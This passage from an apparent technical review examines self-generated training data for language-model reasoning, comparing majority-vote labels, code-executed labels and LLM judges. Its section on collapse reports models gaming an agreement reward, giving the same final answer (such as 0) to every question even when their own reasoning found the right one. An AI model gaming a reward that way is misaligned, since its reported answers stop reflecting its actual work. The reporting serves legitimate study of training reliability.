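Label accuracy can fall without the solver getting any worse. The setter is rewarded for questions that the solver answers inconsistently, so it has to write harder ones as the solver improves. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the questions from all three rounds to the solver from the end of the first round. With GPT-4o's answers as the reference, that solver got 59% of the first round's questions right, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. Its labels would probably have got worse even if it had stopped learning after the first round.

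In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the setter also became better at finding doubtful questions. The share of its questions that fell within the target range of disagreement rose from 47.5% in the first round to 70.9% in the fifth. The researchers regard the falling label accuracy as a natural result of moving to harder questions.

A setter can also split the solver's answers by writing a bad question. If a question has two possible readings and the solver follows each of them half the time, the setter earns the full reward under R-Zero's formula, even though neither answer should be the label. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, saw this kind of decay in a loop that trains on images. As training went on, the setter produced more questions with errors of meaning, more that only seemed difficult, and some with no valid answer. It also drifted towards a few easy-to-write types, such as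 counting. Their remedy includes a check on each question's validity, but the checking model shares all its parameters with the solver, so it will probably miss many of the faults the solver misses.

Difficulty doesn't seem to account for the whole decline, though. In R-Zero and VisPlay, the solver from the previous round labels each round's questions by majority vote. In VisPlay, that solver's accuracy without voting hardly changed over the three rounds, at 39.0%, 42.5% and 41.5%, while the accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%. The benefit of voting therefore shrank from 33 points to about 20. The solver gave the right answer about as often as before, but on more questions a wrong answer outnumbered it. The same calculation for R-Zero gives a benefit of 31 points in the first round and 18 in the third, though each figure is rough because there were only 200 questions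 per round.

This may be because the setter found questions with one particularly tempting wrong answer, or because training made the solver's mistakes more consistent.

### A solver that learns its own mistakes

The half-empty tank problem shows how a solver's mistakes can become more consistent. Suppose the solver gives the wrong answer, 7.5, in 45% of samples and the right one, 3.75, in 40%, and the remaining 15% are scattered over other answers. The vote settles on 7.5, so training rewards that answer. An idealised training step turns the old probability p of each answer a into a new probability p′:

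$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{0.5\,r(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{0.5\,r(b)}}$$

The reward r is 1 for the answer that matches the label and 0 for all others. The step multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This exactly maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The factor of 0.5 sets the strength of that penalty and is only an illustration.

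After one step, the wrong answer rises from 45% to 57% and the right answer falls from 40% to 31%. After two steps, the wrong answer is at 69% and the right answer is at 23%. With a correct label, the right answer would instead rise to 52% after one step, and the wrong answer would fall to 36%.

Later votes also become less likely to correct the label. Before any training, a vote over ten samples would have chosen 3.75 about 43% of the time. After one training step in favour of 7.5, the chance falls to 18%, and after two it falls to 5%. The first vote was close to a coin toss, yet it largely determines which answer the solver ends up with. R-Zero's filter selects questions on which the vote is about this close.

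Real training changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so training on one question also affects its answers to others. R-Zero writes new questions in each round, so rewarding 7.5 does lasting harm only if it strengthens a habit, such as skipping the word "half", that also affects later questions. Such a habit could make the vote wrong on a question that the solver would previously have labelled correctly by a narrow margin.

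The best evidence for this mechanism comes from experiments without a setter, where the questions can't get harder. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing competition problems but withheld the answers. At each update the model answered a problem 32 times, and every response that matched the majority earned a reward. On two of the three training sets, the model improved about as much on unseen tests as one trained with the true answers. On all three sets, its best score was roughly twice the base model's. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved at the normal rate for 400 to 600 updates, and then its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, one of the two easier sets, when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

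As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward jumped because it had learned to produce answers that almost always matched each other. Shafayat and colleagues found that its outputs were essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such a dramatic failure. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems, once with votes as labels and once with the true answers. With votes, the share of responses that matched the majority rose much faster and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time. Training on votes raised the score on those problems from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7%. The second figure is an upper bound, since that model trained on the test's own answers, but the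 gap shows how much of the apparent learning was only growing agreement.

### One answer to every question

If the only reward is for agreement, the best strategy is to give the same answer to every question, because all the responses then match and each earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse this way, and argue that it becomes more likely when agreeing is easier to learn than solving the problems.

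Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an example of this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using a majority vote over 16 responses as the label. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. Late in training, its trace for a problem about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. On an unrelated question about the top speed of a wheel, the trace contained the correct expression, but the final answer was again 0. Both responses earned the full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but training had taught it not to report the solution.

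Only the Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra mathematical training, improved with vote-based rewards. Rewarding a model for its own confidence, measured from the probabilities it gives to each next word, was even worse and led to collapse in every setting. A standard 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained nothing useful from vote-based rewards, but it did improve if it was first trained to imitate verified reasoning traces. It improved more when it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. A model that already reasons well can therefore gain more from its own votes, probably because more of them are right to begin with and because solving the problem is a relatively easy way for it to reach agreement.

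Setting the labels before training removes the reward for answering 0 to everything. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained base model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained on those. Many of the stored labels must have been wrong, but they differed from problem to problem, so giving the same answer every time would have matched very few of them. Correct labels also stay correct. If the solver starts to overlook the word "half", it is still rewarded for the right reading on problems where the base model read the word properly. Training remained stable, and the model did about as well as the one whose labels changed at every update. In this experiment, then, voting again with an improved model brought little benefit and a serious risk. However, stored labels never become more accurate than the base model's vote.

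Choosing easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the base model's answers agreed most, and the vote-trained model went through them three times without collapsing. It performed about as well as a model trained on the whole set with true answers. This selection is nearly the reverse of R-Zero's filter, which discards the questions with the highest agreement. Shafayat and colleagues also found that a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the data, was enough to show when to stop training.

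### Can the labels get better?

In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that label accuracy on harder problems rose over three rounds of a loop called EasyRL. They took 20,000 existing mathematics problems, kept the answers to 2,000 easy ones, and hid the answers to 18,000 harder ones. The model first trains on the 2,000 true labels. It then answers each of the other problems twice and accepts a label immediately if the two answers match. It reconsiders its proposed answers to moderately uncertain problems and leaves the most uncertain ones for a later round. Agreement between the answers also rose over the three rounds.

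The resulting models did slightly better than models trained with true answers to all 20,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.6, compared with 49.5 for its counterpart trained on true answers. Yu and colleagues also had real answers to check against, so this is firmer evidence about label accuracy than any of the declines measured with a reference model.

EasyRL's result contradicts R-Zero's less than it seems to, because Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of problems. R-Zero's solver didn't get worse on a fixed set either, answering 59% of the first round's questions correctly after one round of training and 61% after three. R-Zero's labels deteriorated because each round brought new questions, chosen to be difficult for the current solver. EasyRL has no question setter, starts with the most consistent answers, and includes true labels in every round's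 training data. Any of these differences could explain why its labels improved. When Yu and colleagues left out the initial training on true labels, average scores fell by 2.0 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.5 for the larger one. Leaving out the selection of reliable labels lowered them more, by 5.3 and 3.9 points.

Falling label accuracy is also a poor predictor of when a model will start to get worse. Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero with three sizes of model, and in the first round the labels for all three were about 70% accurate when checked against Gemini's answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, at 70.6%, reached its best score in that round and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when its labels were only 48.8% accurate, and declined in the fourth. They found no level of label noise that triggered collapse in every model. They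 suggest that training only on self-generated data may also do harm by narrowing what a model produces or amplifying its biases.

Before that decline, R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics from 42.6 to about 49, higher than a rival method that checks its answers by running code. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average also rose, from 45.7 to a peak of 48.5, while its label accuracy was falling. It reached 46.9 even with plain majority votes as labels. The timing of the training also mattered. When the model trained on each round's questions and answers together, its mathematics scores eventually fell below their starting point. The scores kept rising when the answers lagged one round behind the questions, even though the labels came from the same correction check.

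The percentage of wrong labels doesn't show what kind of mistakes they are. If half of a solver's labels are wrong because of unrelated slips, the errors may largely cancel out, while the correct labels all favour sound reasoning. Fewer wrong labels could do more damage if they all reward the same bad habit, and such errors are especially likely when the labels come from the solver's own majority votes.

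## How does running code fix the correct answer?

A majority vote takes its label from the solver, so changing the solver can change the labels. For some questions, a program can supply the label instead. Predicting what a piece of code returns, integrating a function and filling in a Sudoku grid are formal tasks, which a computer can execute as they stand. But someone has to translate a word problem into code first, and may translate it wrongly.

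### Three ways to get a label from a program

The most direct way is to run a program forward and record its output. For example, a function might drop the even numbers from a list and multiply the rest. Python returns 15 for the list [3, 4, 5], so the label is 15. The solver has to predict this output without running the code. If it fails to drop the 4 and answers 60, the label is still 15, even if every sample contains the same mistake.

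Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so a setter can start from the solution and work back to the question. For example, differentiation follows fixed rules, while its reverse, integration, often takes insight. A setter can pick the function x sin x + cos x, differentiate it to get x cos x, and ask for a function whose derivative is x cos x. The original function is the label. To check the pair, a program differentiates the label and compares the result with the function in the question. If the setter had mistakenly recorded x sin x − cos x as the label, the derivative would be x cos x + 2 sin x, and the pair would fail.

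For a small puzzle, a program can try every possible answer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that at least one of the two is a sage. The program tests four combinations. If both were sages, Zoey's statement would be false. If Zoey were a sage and Riley a fool, Riley would be telling the truth, which a fool never does. If both were fools, Zoey would be telling the truth. That leaves Zoey as the fool and Riley as the sage. Because the search covers every case, it also proves that the puzzle has exactly one answer, which agreement between solvers could not prove.

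### Puzzles from templates

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators for puzzles and problems in areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. Each generator is a human-written program that fills a template with new values, so the supply of questions is practically unlimited. Its settings control the difficulty by changing, for instance, the number of islanders and the complexity of their statements, or the number of blank cells in a Sudoku. Each generator also comes with a verifier. No language model writes the questions or the answers, so the labels can't pick up mistakes from models in the solver's family.

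People can still make mistakes in a template, and every question it produces then has the same fault. One of the library's published examples asks for the shortest path through a grid. The instructions call for a list of directions, but the last sentence asks for the length of the path. The recorded answer is "up right right". A solver that answered 3 would have followed the last sentence, but would presumably get no credit. But correcting the template once fixes every future question, whereas errors in model-written questions have to be found one by one.

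Training on generated puzzles can improve a model's performance on ordinary mathematics, but not reliably. Stojanovski and colleagues used GRPO to train two 3-billion-parameter models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on the competition problems of MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K. These last three gains are small enough to be due to chance.

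Other groups have extended the approach. *TRON* (2026) describes 520 generators for questions about images, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated puzzles to train models on finished solutions rather than with rewards. The main limit is coverage, because someone has to write a generator for each kind of problem. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators work poorly for subjects that need broad knowledge or creativity, or whose answers have no fixed structure.

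### Letting the model write the programs

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for human-written generators by having the model write the programs. A single model acts as both setter and solver, and it trains on triples (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input and o = p(i) is the output. The setter proposes only p and i. Python still runs the program to compute o, so the model can't record a wrong output.

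Each triple can give rise to different tasks, depending on which part the solver has to work out. The function that drops even numbers and multiplies the rest would give these:

| Task | What the solver sees | A correct answer | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and the input [3, 4, 5] | 15 | Compares it with the recorded output |
| Find an input | The program and the output 15 | [15, 2] | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
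| Infer the program | A short description and half of the input–output pairs | Any program that fits | Runs it on the inputs, including the hidden ones |

When the task is to find an input that produces a given output, several answers are often correct, so requiring the solver's input to match the setter's would reject some correct answers. Zhao and colleagues show a case where the solver found a different input from the original, and it counted as correct because the program returned the required output.

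For the program-inference task, the setter takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a short message about it. Python then runs the program to compute the outputs. Hiding half of the input-output pairs from the solver stops it from writing a list of special cases, such as "if the input is [3, 4, 5], return 15".

Every proposed program has to pass three checks before it becomes a task. It must run without an error and return something. It must not use certain Python modules that could damage the system it runs on, such as those for starting other processes. It must also be deterministic. If a program picked a number at random, its recorded output would be only one of many possible results, so a solver could reason perfectly and still not match it.

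No finite number of runs can prove that a program is deterministic. To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. A program that returns one of two values with equal probability passes this test half the time, and one that gives an unusual result once in a hundred runs passes 98% of the time. Much of the protection therefore comes from the list of forbidden modules, which includes Python's tools for random numbers, dates and times. Both runs also take place in a single Python session, but Python can list a set of words in a different order each time it starts. A program that returns such a list might pass and still give a different output in a later session.

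The setter's reward for a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts, except that it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved in half the attempts earns 0.5, and one solved only once earns 0.875. R-Zero would discard a question on which the solver's answers agreed that rarely, partly because its label would be doubtful. In Absolute Zero, the label doesn't depend on the solver's answers, so the setter can propose much harder tasks.

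The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged. Training on the resulting tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 27.5 to 38.4, although the training included no mathematics problems. Other researchers got almost exactly the same score by training the same base model on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems. However, the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0, so part of the gain may be ability that many kinds of further training would bring out.

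The variety of tasks also mattered, as the mathematics average reached only 32.0 with output prediction alone. Leaving the setter untrained gave 36.0. Zhao and colleagues didn't test replacing Python's outputs with a majority vote on the same tasks, so their results show that the method works but not how much of the gain comes from exact labels.

### What the interpreter guarantees

For output prediction, running the code guarantees only that the label is the value Python returned for that program and input. It doesn't guarantee that the program does what its name or comments suggest, or that predicting its output teaches anything useful. When the task is to find an input, any input that produces the required output is correct, so running the program on the proposed input is enough to check the answer.

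The guarantee is weaker when the task is to infer a program. Passing the tests shows only that the solver's program gives the right outputs for the inputs tested, and infinitely many programs could do that. Zhao and colleagues also place no restrictions on the setter's message, so a misleading description can reach the solver.

The guarantee for outputs doesn't weaken as the model changes, because the model's parameters play no part in computing the label. Writing θ for the parameters, the two kinds of label are

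$$y_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_a \, \pi_\theta(a \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{run}} = p(i)$$

where π_θ(a | x) is the probability that the solver gives answer a to question x. The vote, taken here over many samples, can change whenever training changes θ. The result of running p on i contains no θ. If training teaches the solver to forget about dropping even numbers, its own votes will start to favour 60, but Python will still return 15. A triple from the first round is therefore as reliable in the hundredth, whereas R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% accuracy in three rounds.

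If the setter gets worse, more of its programs will crash or run too long, which lowers the yield but not the label precision.

This holds only as far as the checks are complete, and training can increase the errors caused by any gaps. Suppose an unstable program passes the two-run test. The solver will often fail to match its recorded output, so the program will look difficult and earn the setter a high reward. The setter may then learn to write more programs like it, which would raise the error rate of the same verifier. This is a good reason to audit accepted tasks throughout training, starting with those the solver fails most often.

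### Rewarding the setter only for valid problems

In Absolute Zero, the setter never has to know the answer to its own question. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, take the other approach in a method called VHG. Their setter writes a problem x together with a proposed answer y, and a verifier V returns 1 if the pair is valid and 0 if not. The setter's reward is

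$$R(x, y) = V(x, y)\,\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(x, y)\bigr)$$

where acc is the share of the solver's attempts that match y. The main test case is integration. SymPy checks that both expressions are well formed, differentiates the proposed answer, and tests whether the result equals the function in the question.

Suppose the setter asks for the integral of x cos x and supplies the correct answer, and the solver gets it right in two of ten attempts. The setter earns 0.8. If the setter had supplied the wrong answer, x sin x − cos x, the solver would probably have matched it even less often. The verifier gives the setter 0 for this mistake, which would otherwise have earned close to the full reward.

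The setter's progress fits these incentives. It could earn a reward for difficulty only when its answer was correct, so it had to learn to give correct answers first. At the start of training, 30.6% of its pairs passed the check. After 50 updates, 65.2% passed, but the valid problems had become slightly easier, with the solver's success rate rising from 36.2% to 42.0%. By 200 updates, 75.5% passed and the solver's success rate on the valid problems had fallen to 17.6%.

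Many of the problems are hard because the setter creates them by differentiating complicated expressions. In one published example, it multiplied a long expression containing roots and exponentials by log x, then differentiated the product. The result was a sum of several untidy terms, and none of the base model's sampled attempts recovered the original product. Checking an answer is still as easy as it was for x cos x. But this approach only produces integrals whose answers the setter can write down, which are a small part of mathematics.

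Exact labels also make it possible to save problems that the solver can't yet solve. Lai and colleagues keep every verified problem and test the latest solver on the whole collection each round. They train on problems that the solver gets right between 10% and 90% of the time, so a problem that no attempt solves in one round can become useful in the next, with its label already known. In the third round, 8.7% of the setter's outputs were valid problems that the solver never got right. A majority vote can't label these problems correctly because no vote is for the right answer.

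### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base as both setter and solver, and also trained it with R-Zero and with plain GRPO. Their main tests come from AntiderivBench, which takes its problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest with a qualifying round and a harder competition. They collected a third test, the Integral Stress Test, from textbooks and online sources. The figures below are pass@1 scores, the average percentage of attempts that are correct.

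| Training | Competition | Qualifier | Stress Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Plain GRPO, with VHG's fine-tuning data | 42.9 | 66.6 | 57.4 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| VHG, one round | 45.4 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |

On the Competition problems, VHG finishes 20.5 points ahead of R-Zero, but the two differ in more than their labels. VHG starts with problems from a university textbook, while R-Zero is designed to start with none. Before the loop starts, VHG's setter also learns from worked examples written by deepseek-chat, a much stronger model. The solver trains on some data beyond the generated problems. The researchers didn't equalise computing time, and VHG's three rounds took about 290 hours on eight high-end processors.

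In the table, adding the worked examples to plain GRPO raised its Competition score from 38.8 to 42.9, so the examples could account for about a third of VHG's 12.2-point lead over plain GRPO. They made almost no difference on the Qualifier and lowered the Stress Test score. Across all the integration problems, after one round, VHG led plain GRPO by 4.3 points and GRPO with worked examples by 5.9 points, which suggests that the generated problems themselves helped.

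R-Zero's Competition score was 31.9 after one round and then slipped, while VHG's kept rising. This would be expected if R-Zero's labels were getting worse and VHG's were not, although VHG also adds to its starting problems in each round. Even with exact labels, VHG's gain across all three tests fell from 2.9 points in the second round to 0.8 in the third.

Lai and colleagues describe this as a comparison of complete systems, not of matched configurations. To isolate the effect of the labels, they would have to rerun VHG with the same textbook problems, fine-tuned setter and computing time, replacing only SymPy's check with a majority vote. Without that experiment, the 20.5 points are better read as the combined effect of all the differences between the systems.

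### An LLM judge in place of SymPy

Most mathematics problems have no quick backward check like differentiation. One problem generated by VHG is to count the divisors of 10! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 10) that are perfect squares. A program could count them and find 30, but it couldn't check a geometry problem, so each kind of question would need its own program. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues therefore replace SymPy with language models. A few fixed rules first remove badly formatted answers and copies of the starting problem. DeepSeek V3.2 then judges whether the problem is well posed and the solution correct. A second judge, GPT-5.4, checks the problems selected for training the solver.

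This version of VHG raised Qwen3-4B-Base's overall score from 56.8% to 69.0% on a set of tests that includes MATH, GSM8K and AIME. Plain GRPO reached 67.6% without the self-play loop, only 1.4 points lower, so most of the gain doesn't depend on generated problems or on the judge. VHG beat R-Zero's best round by 2.8 points overall, but R-Zero did slightly better on GSM8K, whose school-level problems are much easier than the ones VHG aims to produce.

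The small lead doesn't prove that an LLM judge is worse than SymPy, because the subject is different and this version ran for only one round. The conditions also favoured a judge. Both judges are far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter setter and come from other model families, which is when outside checking tends to work best. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems, but they don't report the share of accepted labels that are wrong.

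A judge can also approve a pair that is correct but adds little. In one published example, the setter tried to make a triangle problem harder by adding the condition a/13 = b/15, where a and b are two of the sides. The question asks for tan((A − B)/2) tan(C/2), which always equals (a − b)/(a + b). The new condition makes the problem easier because it alone gives the answer, −1/14. It also follows from the existing conditions, so the problem is still consistent. The judge's instructions didn't ask it to consider difficulty. VHG measures difficulty by the solver's failures, and none of the base model's attempts solved this problem.

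### When noisy labels beat exact ones

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on four base models and found that R-Zero did better in mathematics, even though Absolute Zero uses exact labels. This suggests that exact labels are not all that matters. The OctoThinker models in their comparison are versions of Meta's Llama with further training. The mathematics figures are averages over seven tests, and the general reasoning figures are averages over three tests that cover many subjects.

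| Base model | Tests | No training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 42.57 | 46.42 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | General reasoning | 26.34 | 29.33 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48.64 | 52.68 | 53.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | General reasoning | 31.98 | 34.40 | 34.50 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Mathematics | 26.64 | 27.23 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-3B | General reasoning | 7.47 | 16.03 | 11.12 |
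| OctoThinker-8B | Mathematics | 36.41 | 36.60 | 38.52 |
| OctoThinker-8B | General reasoning | 11.70 | 18.40 | 23.00 |

The most likely explanation is that R-Zero's training problems are closer to the test questions. Huang and colleagues instruct its setter to write competition mathematics problems, so its solver trains on the kind of question that appears in the tests. Absolute Zero trains only on Python programs, so any gain in mathematics has to carry over from code. Although many of R-Zero's labels are wrong, its solver still gets a large number of correctly labelled mathematics problems.

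Other results from Huang and colleagues support this. They trained solvers on questions from a setter that had no training of its own, with majority votes as labels. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics average to 45.01, a gain nearly two thirds as large as Absolute Zero's. Practising on mathematics questions therefore helped considerably, even when the questions were unsophisticated and the labels came from votes. For both Qwen models, R-Zero's lead was also smaller on general reasoning than on mathematics.

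The OctoThinker results are less clear. Absolute Zero barely improved these models in mathematics, which suggests that practice with code carried over poorly. In general reasoning, it was well ahead of R-Zero on the smaller model and well behind on the larger one, and domain match doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't include a coding test, which would have been useful because Absolute Zero should have the advantage there.

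The results also vary by test. Nearly half of R-Zero's average lead on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model comes from a single test, Minerva, which uses university course material. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero did better on the two hardest tests, scoring 18.4 against 15.4 on AIME 2024 and 18.2 against 13.3 on AIME 2025. Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that exact labels matter more on hard questions. The methods also differ in training algorithm and in whether the setter and solver share parameters. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods.

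Lai and colleagues trained both R-Zero and VHG on integrals, which reduces the difference in domain. VHG, which had exact labels, did much better, though its textbook problems and fine-tuned setter may also have helped. The two comparisons suggest that a developer who wants a model to improve at mathematics may gain more from imperfectly labelled mathematics problems than from perfectly labelled code, but should use an exact check wherever the mathematics allows one.

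## What can a program that runs correctly still get wrong?

Running a program gives exact labels for formal tasks, but when a question is written in ordinary language, a language model usually has to translate it into code first. Running that code shows its output, but not whether the code answers the question.

Suppose a setter asks in how many ways three children can share ten identical sweets if each child gets at least one. A model might write this program, which goes through the possible splits and counts them:

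```python
count = 0
for first in range(11):
    for second in range(11 - first):
        third = 10 - first - second
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The program prints 66, but the right answer is 36. Its loops start at zero, so it also counts splits that leave a child with nothing. This is a translation error, because the program leaves out the question's last condition and correctly answers the question that remains. Absolute Zero's three checks wouldn't catch the error, because the code runs, uses no forbidden modules and gives the same result every time.

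### How often running programs are wrong

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave three models descriptions of 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers or choosing sites for warehouses. The models wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers ran the programs on 4,577 versions of the problems with different numbers. A reference checker then tested every solution the programs returned.

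The models worked in three ways. In plain Python, they had to write the whole search. In the other two, they stated only the variables and conditions, using either Python or MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems, and an established solver, OR-Tools, did the search. The table gives the share of returned solutions that were correct, which is the label precision if the solutions are used as labels.

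| Model | Plain Python | OR-Tools through Python | OR-Tools through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Even with a dependable solver, between 11% and 16% of the solutions in the middle column were wrong. MiniZinc was more precise, partly because it checks that a description is well formed before running it. But it produced fewer solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex got a solution for 57% of the versions through MiniZinc and 79% through Python. Some of the errors in the plain Python column come from the search rather than the translation, since a home-made search can obey every condition and still miss the best solution.

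Wang and colleagues examined 750 rejected solutions from the middle column, all from the twelve problems where the most common type of error occurred most often. Every one contained a mistake in translating the problem's wording into code. In 38% of cases the model dropped one or two conditions from a long description, as in the sweets program. In 36% it arranged the output differently from what the checker expected, which is a milder fault. In another 16% it mistook the problem for a famous one and wrote the code for that. In the remaining 10% it misread markers, such as a zero in the input with a special meaning.

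There were fewer separate mistakes than these percentages suggest. Each program ran on every version of its problem, so a few dozen programs at most produced all 750 errors. Similarly, in a synthetic dataset that reuses one program for many questions, leaving one condition out of the program would make the label wrong for every question that depends on that condition.

Asking for faster code reduced the precision of DeepSeek, the weakest model, from 83.9% to 67.8% with OR-Tools through Python. One cause was that DeepSeek added limits on the answer without proving they were valid.

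### Repairing code until it runs

A program that crashes leaves an error message that the model can use to find the mistake, but the sweets program leaves only the number 66. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes on IndustryOR, a set of business planning problems. Programs that ran and gave a wrong answer were more common than programs that crashed or left the solver without a feasible solution. When the model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected only 21.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 66.7% of the crashes and infeasible results.

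They trained another model to recognise code that matches its description, using programs that ran but returned a wrong value and correct programs that they had deliberately damaged. This model then guided a search for better programs and chose among the results. Accuracy on IndustryOR rose from 47.6% with ordinary prompting to 64.3%, which left more than a third of the answers wrong.

Repair can also introduce translation errors. *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a debugging model that worked through one error message after another and sometimes produced a program for a different equation. In one case, the program should have simulated a substance spreading out while a current carried it along, but the repaired code ran and simulated only the spreading. Letting a model retry until its code runs will therefore save some good questions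 but also let in some wrong labels that a crash would have kept out.

### Loong: comparing code with written reasoning

A second answer, reached without code, might expose errors like these. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2026) presents a data generator built on this idea for CAMEL-AI, an open-source research group. The generator starts with 8,729 vetted questions in 12 domains, including finance, logic and medicine. The largest domain, chemistry, has 3,076 questions, and the smallest, computational biology, has 51.

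These seed questions come with answers, which makes many translation errors easy to catch. For advanced mathematics, for example, the team took competition problems, had OpenAI's o3-mini write a program for each, and kept only the 1,611 problems whose programs reproduced the known answer.

A new question has no known answer. A model writes the question, then a program to solve it, and the program's output becomes the candidate label. In Loong's design, a model also works out the answer in words, and the item is accepted if the two answers agree. On the sweets question, the program gives 66. A solver that gives each child one sweet before sharing out the other seven gets 36, so the item is rejected.

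Huang and colleagues argue that the two methods are so different that they will rarely agree on a wrong answer. This is convincing for calculation errors, which Python doesn't make, but less so for misreadings, because both methods start from the same sentence. A solver that overlooks "at least one" will also get 66. Ma and Zhang's experiment gives the argument some support, since programs corrected a few wrong majority votes that further written answers could not.

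Loong generates questions in three ways. Few-shot prompting shows the model some seed questions and asks for similar ones, Self-Instruct asks for more varied ones, and Evol-Instruct rewrites seed questions to make them more complex. The published tests of the generator used a slightly different check. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 100 questions for each domain and method, along with the programs. DeepSeek-R1, as the LLM judge, then decided whether each question made sense and whether its program solved it.

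In logic, 92.6% of the few-shot items ran and satisfied the judge. The judge rejected 44.8% of the Self-Instruct items, and 55.0% of the Evol-Instruct programs did not run. In physics, 93.9% of the few-shot items and 82.0% of the Self-Instruct items passed. The judge rejected 29.8% of the Evol-Instruct items and another 14.0% did not run, so about 56% passed.

The pass rate does not measure label precision, because the team didn't have people check how many of the passed items were right or how many of the rejected ones were wrong. The only certain failures are the programs that crashed. When the team tested solvers, another LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the answers, though Huang and colleagues say they want to replace LLM judges with specialised verifiers. They have not trained a model on the data and leave reinforcement learning to future work. Loong therefore shows how to produce such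 items and how often they fail a first check, but not whether they make good training data.

### A hard question or a wrong label?

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how difficult the new physics questions were by having two models answer them and counting how often the answers matched the labels.

| Solver | Seed questions | Few-shot | Self-Instruct | Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
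| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.8% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.4% | 93.2% | 87.4% | 70.3% |

They conclude that Evol-Instruct produces much harder questions. But apart from the seeds, the labels in this table come from GPT-4.1-mini's programs, and a solver that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong label counts as having failed. Let q be the share of labels that are right, s the solver's accuracy on the questions with right labels, and m the chance that it matches a wrong one. Then

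$$\text{measured accuracy} = q\,s + (1-q)\,m$$

One measured number can't separate these quantities. Suppose that the Evol-Instruct questions were no harder for DeepSeek-R1 than the few-shot ones, so that s is 93.2%, and that the model never matched a wrong label. The measured 70.3% would then mean that about 75% of the labels were right. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives 67%. Wrong labels on a quarter to a third of the questions could therefore produce the whole drop. Such an error rate is plausible, since the judge had rejected about 35% of the Evol-Instruct physics items that ran, and Huang and colleagues don't state whether they removed those items before measuring difficulty. The questions probably did become harder too, but the table can't show by how much.

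A wrong label can also make a question look easy. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions and the programs, and was then one of the two solvers. If it misreads a question the same way when writing the program and when answering it, its answer matches the wrong label.

Selecting training questions by how often a solver fails can also select for wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the solver never matches them, while it fails on 20% of the other questions. It then fails on 28% of all questions, and keeping only those would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 36%. VHG could safely keep its unsolved integrals because SymPy had already checked the answers.

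### Weak tests and faulty tests

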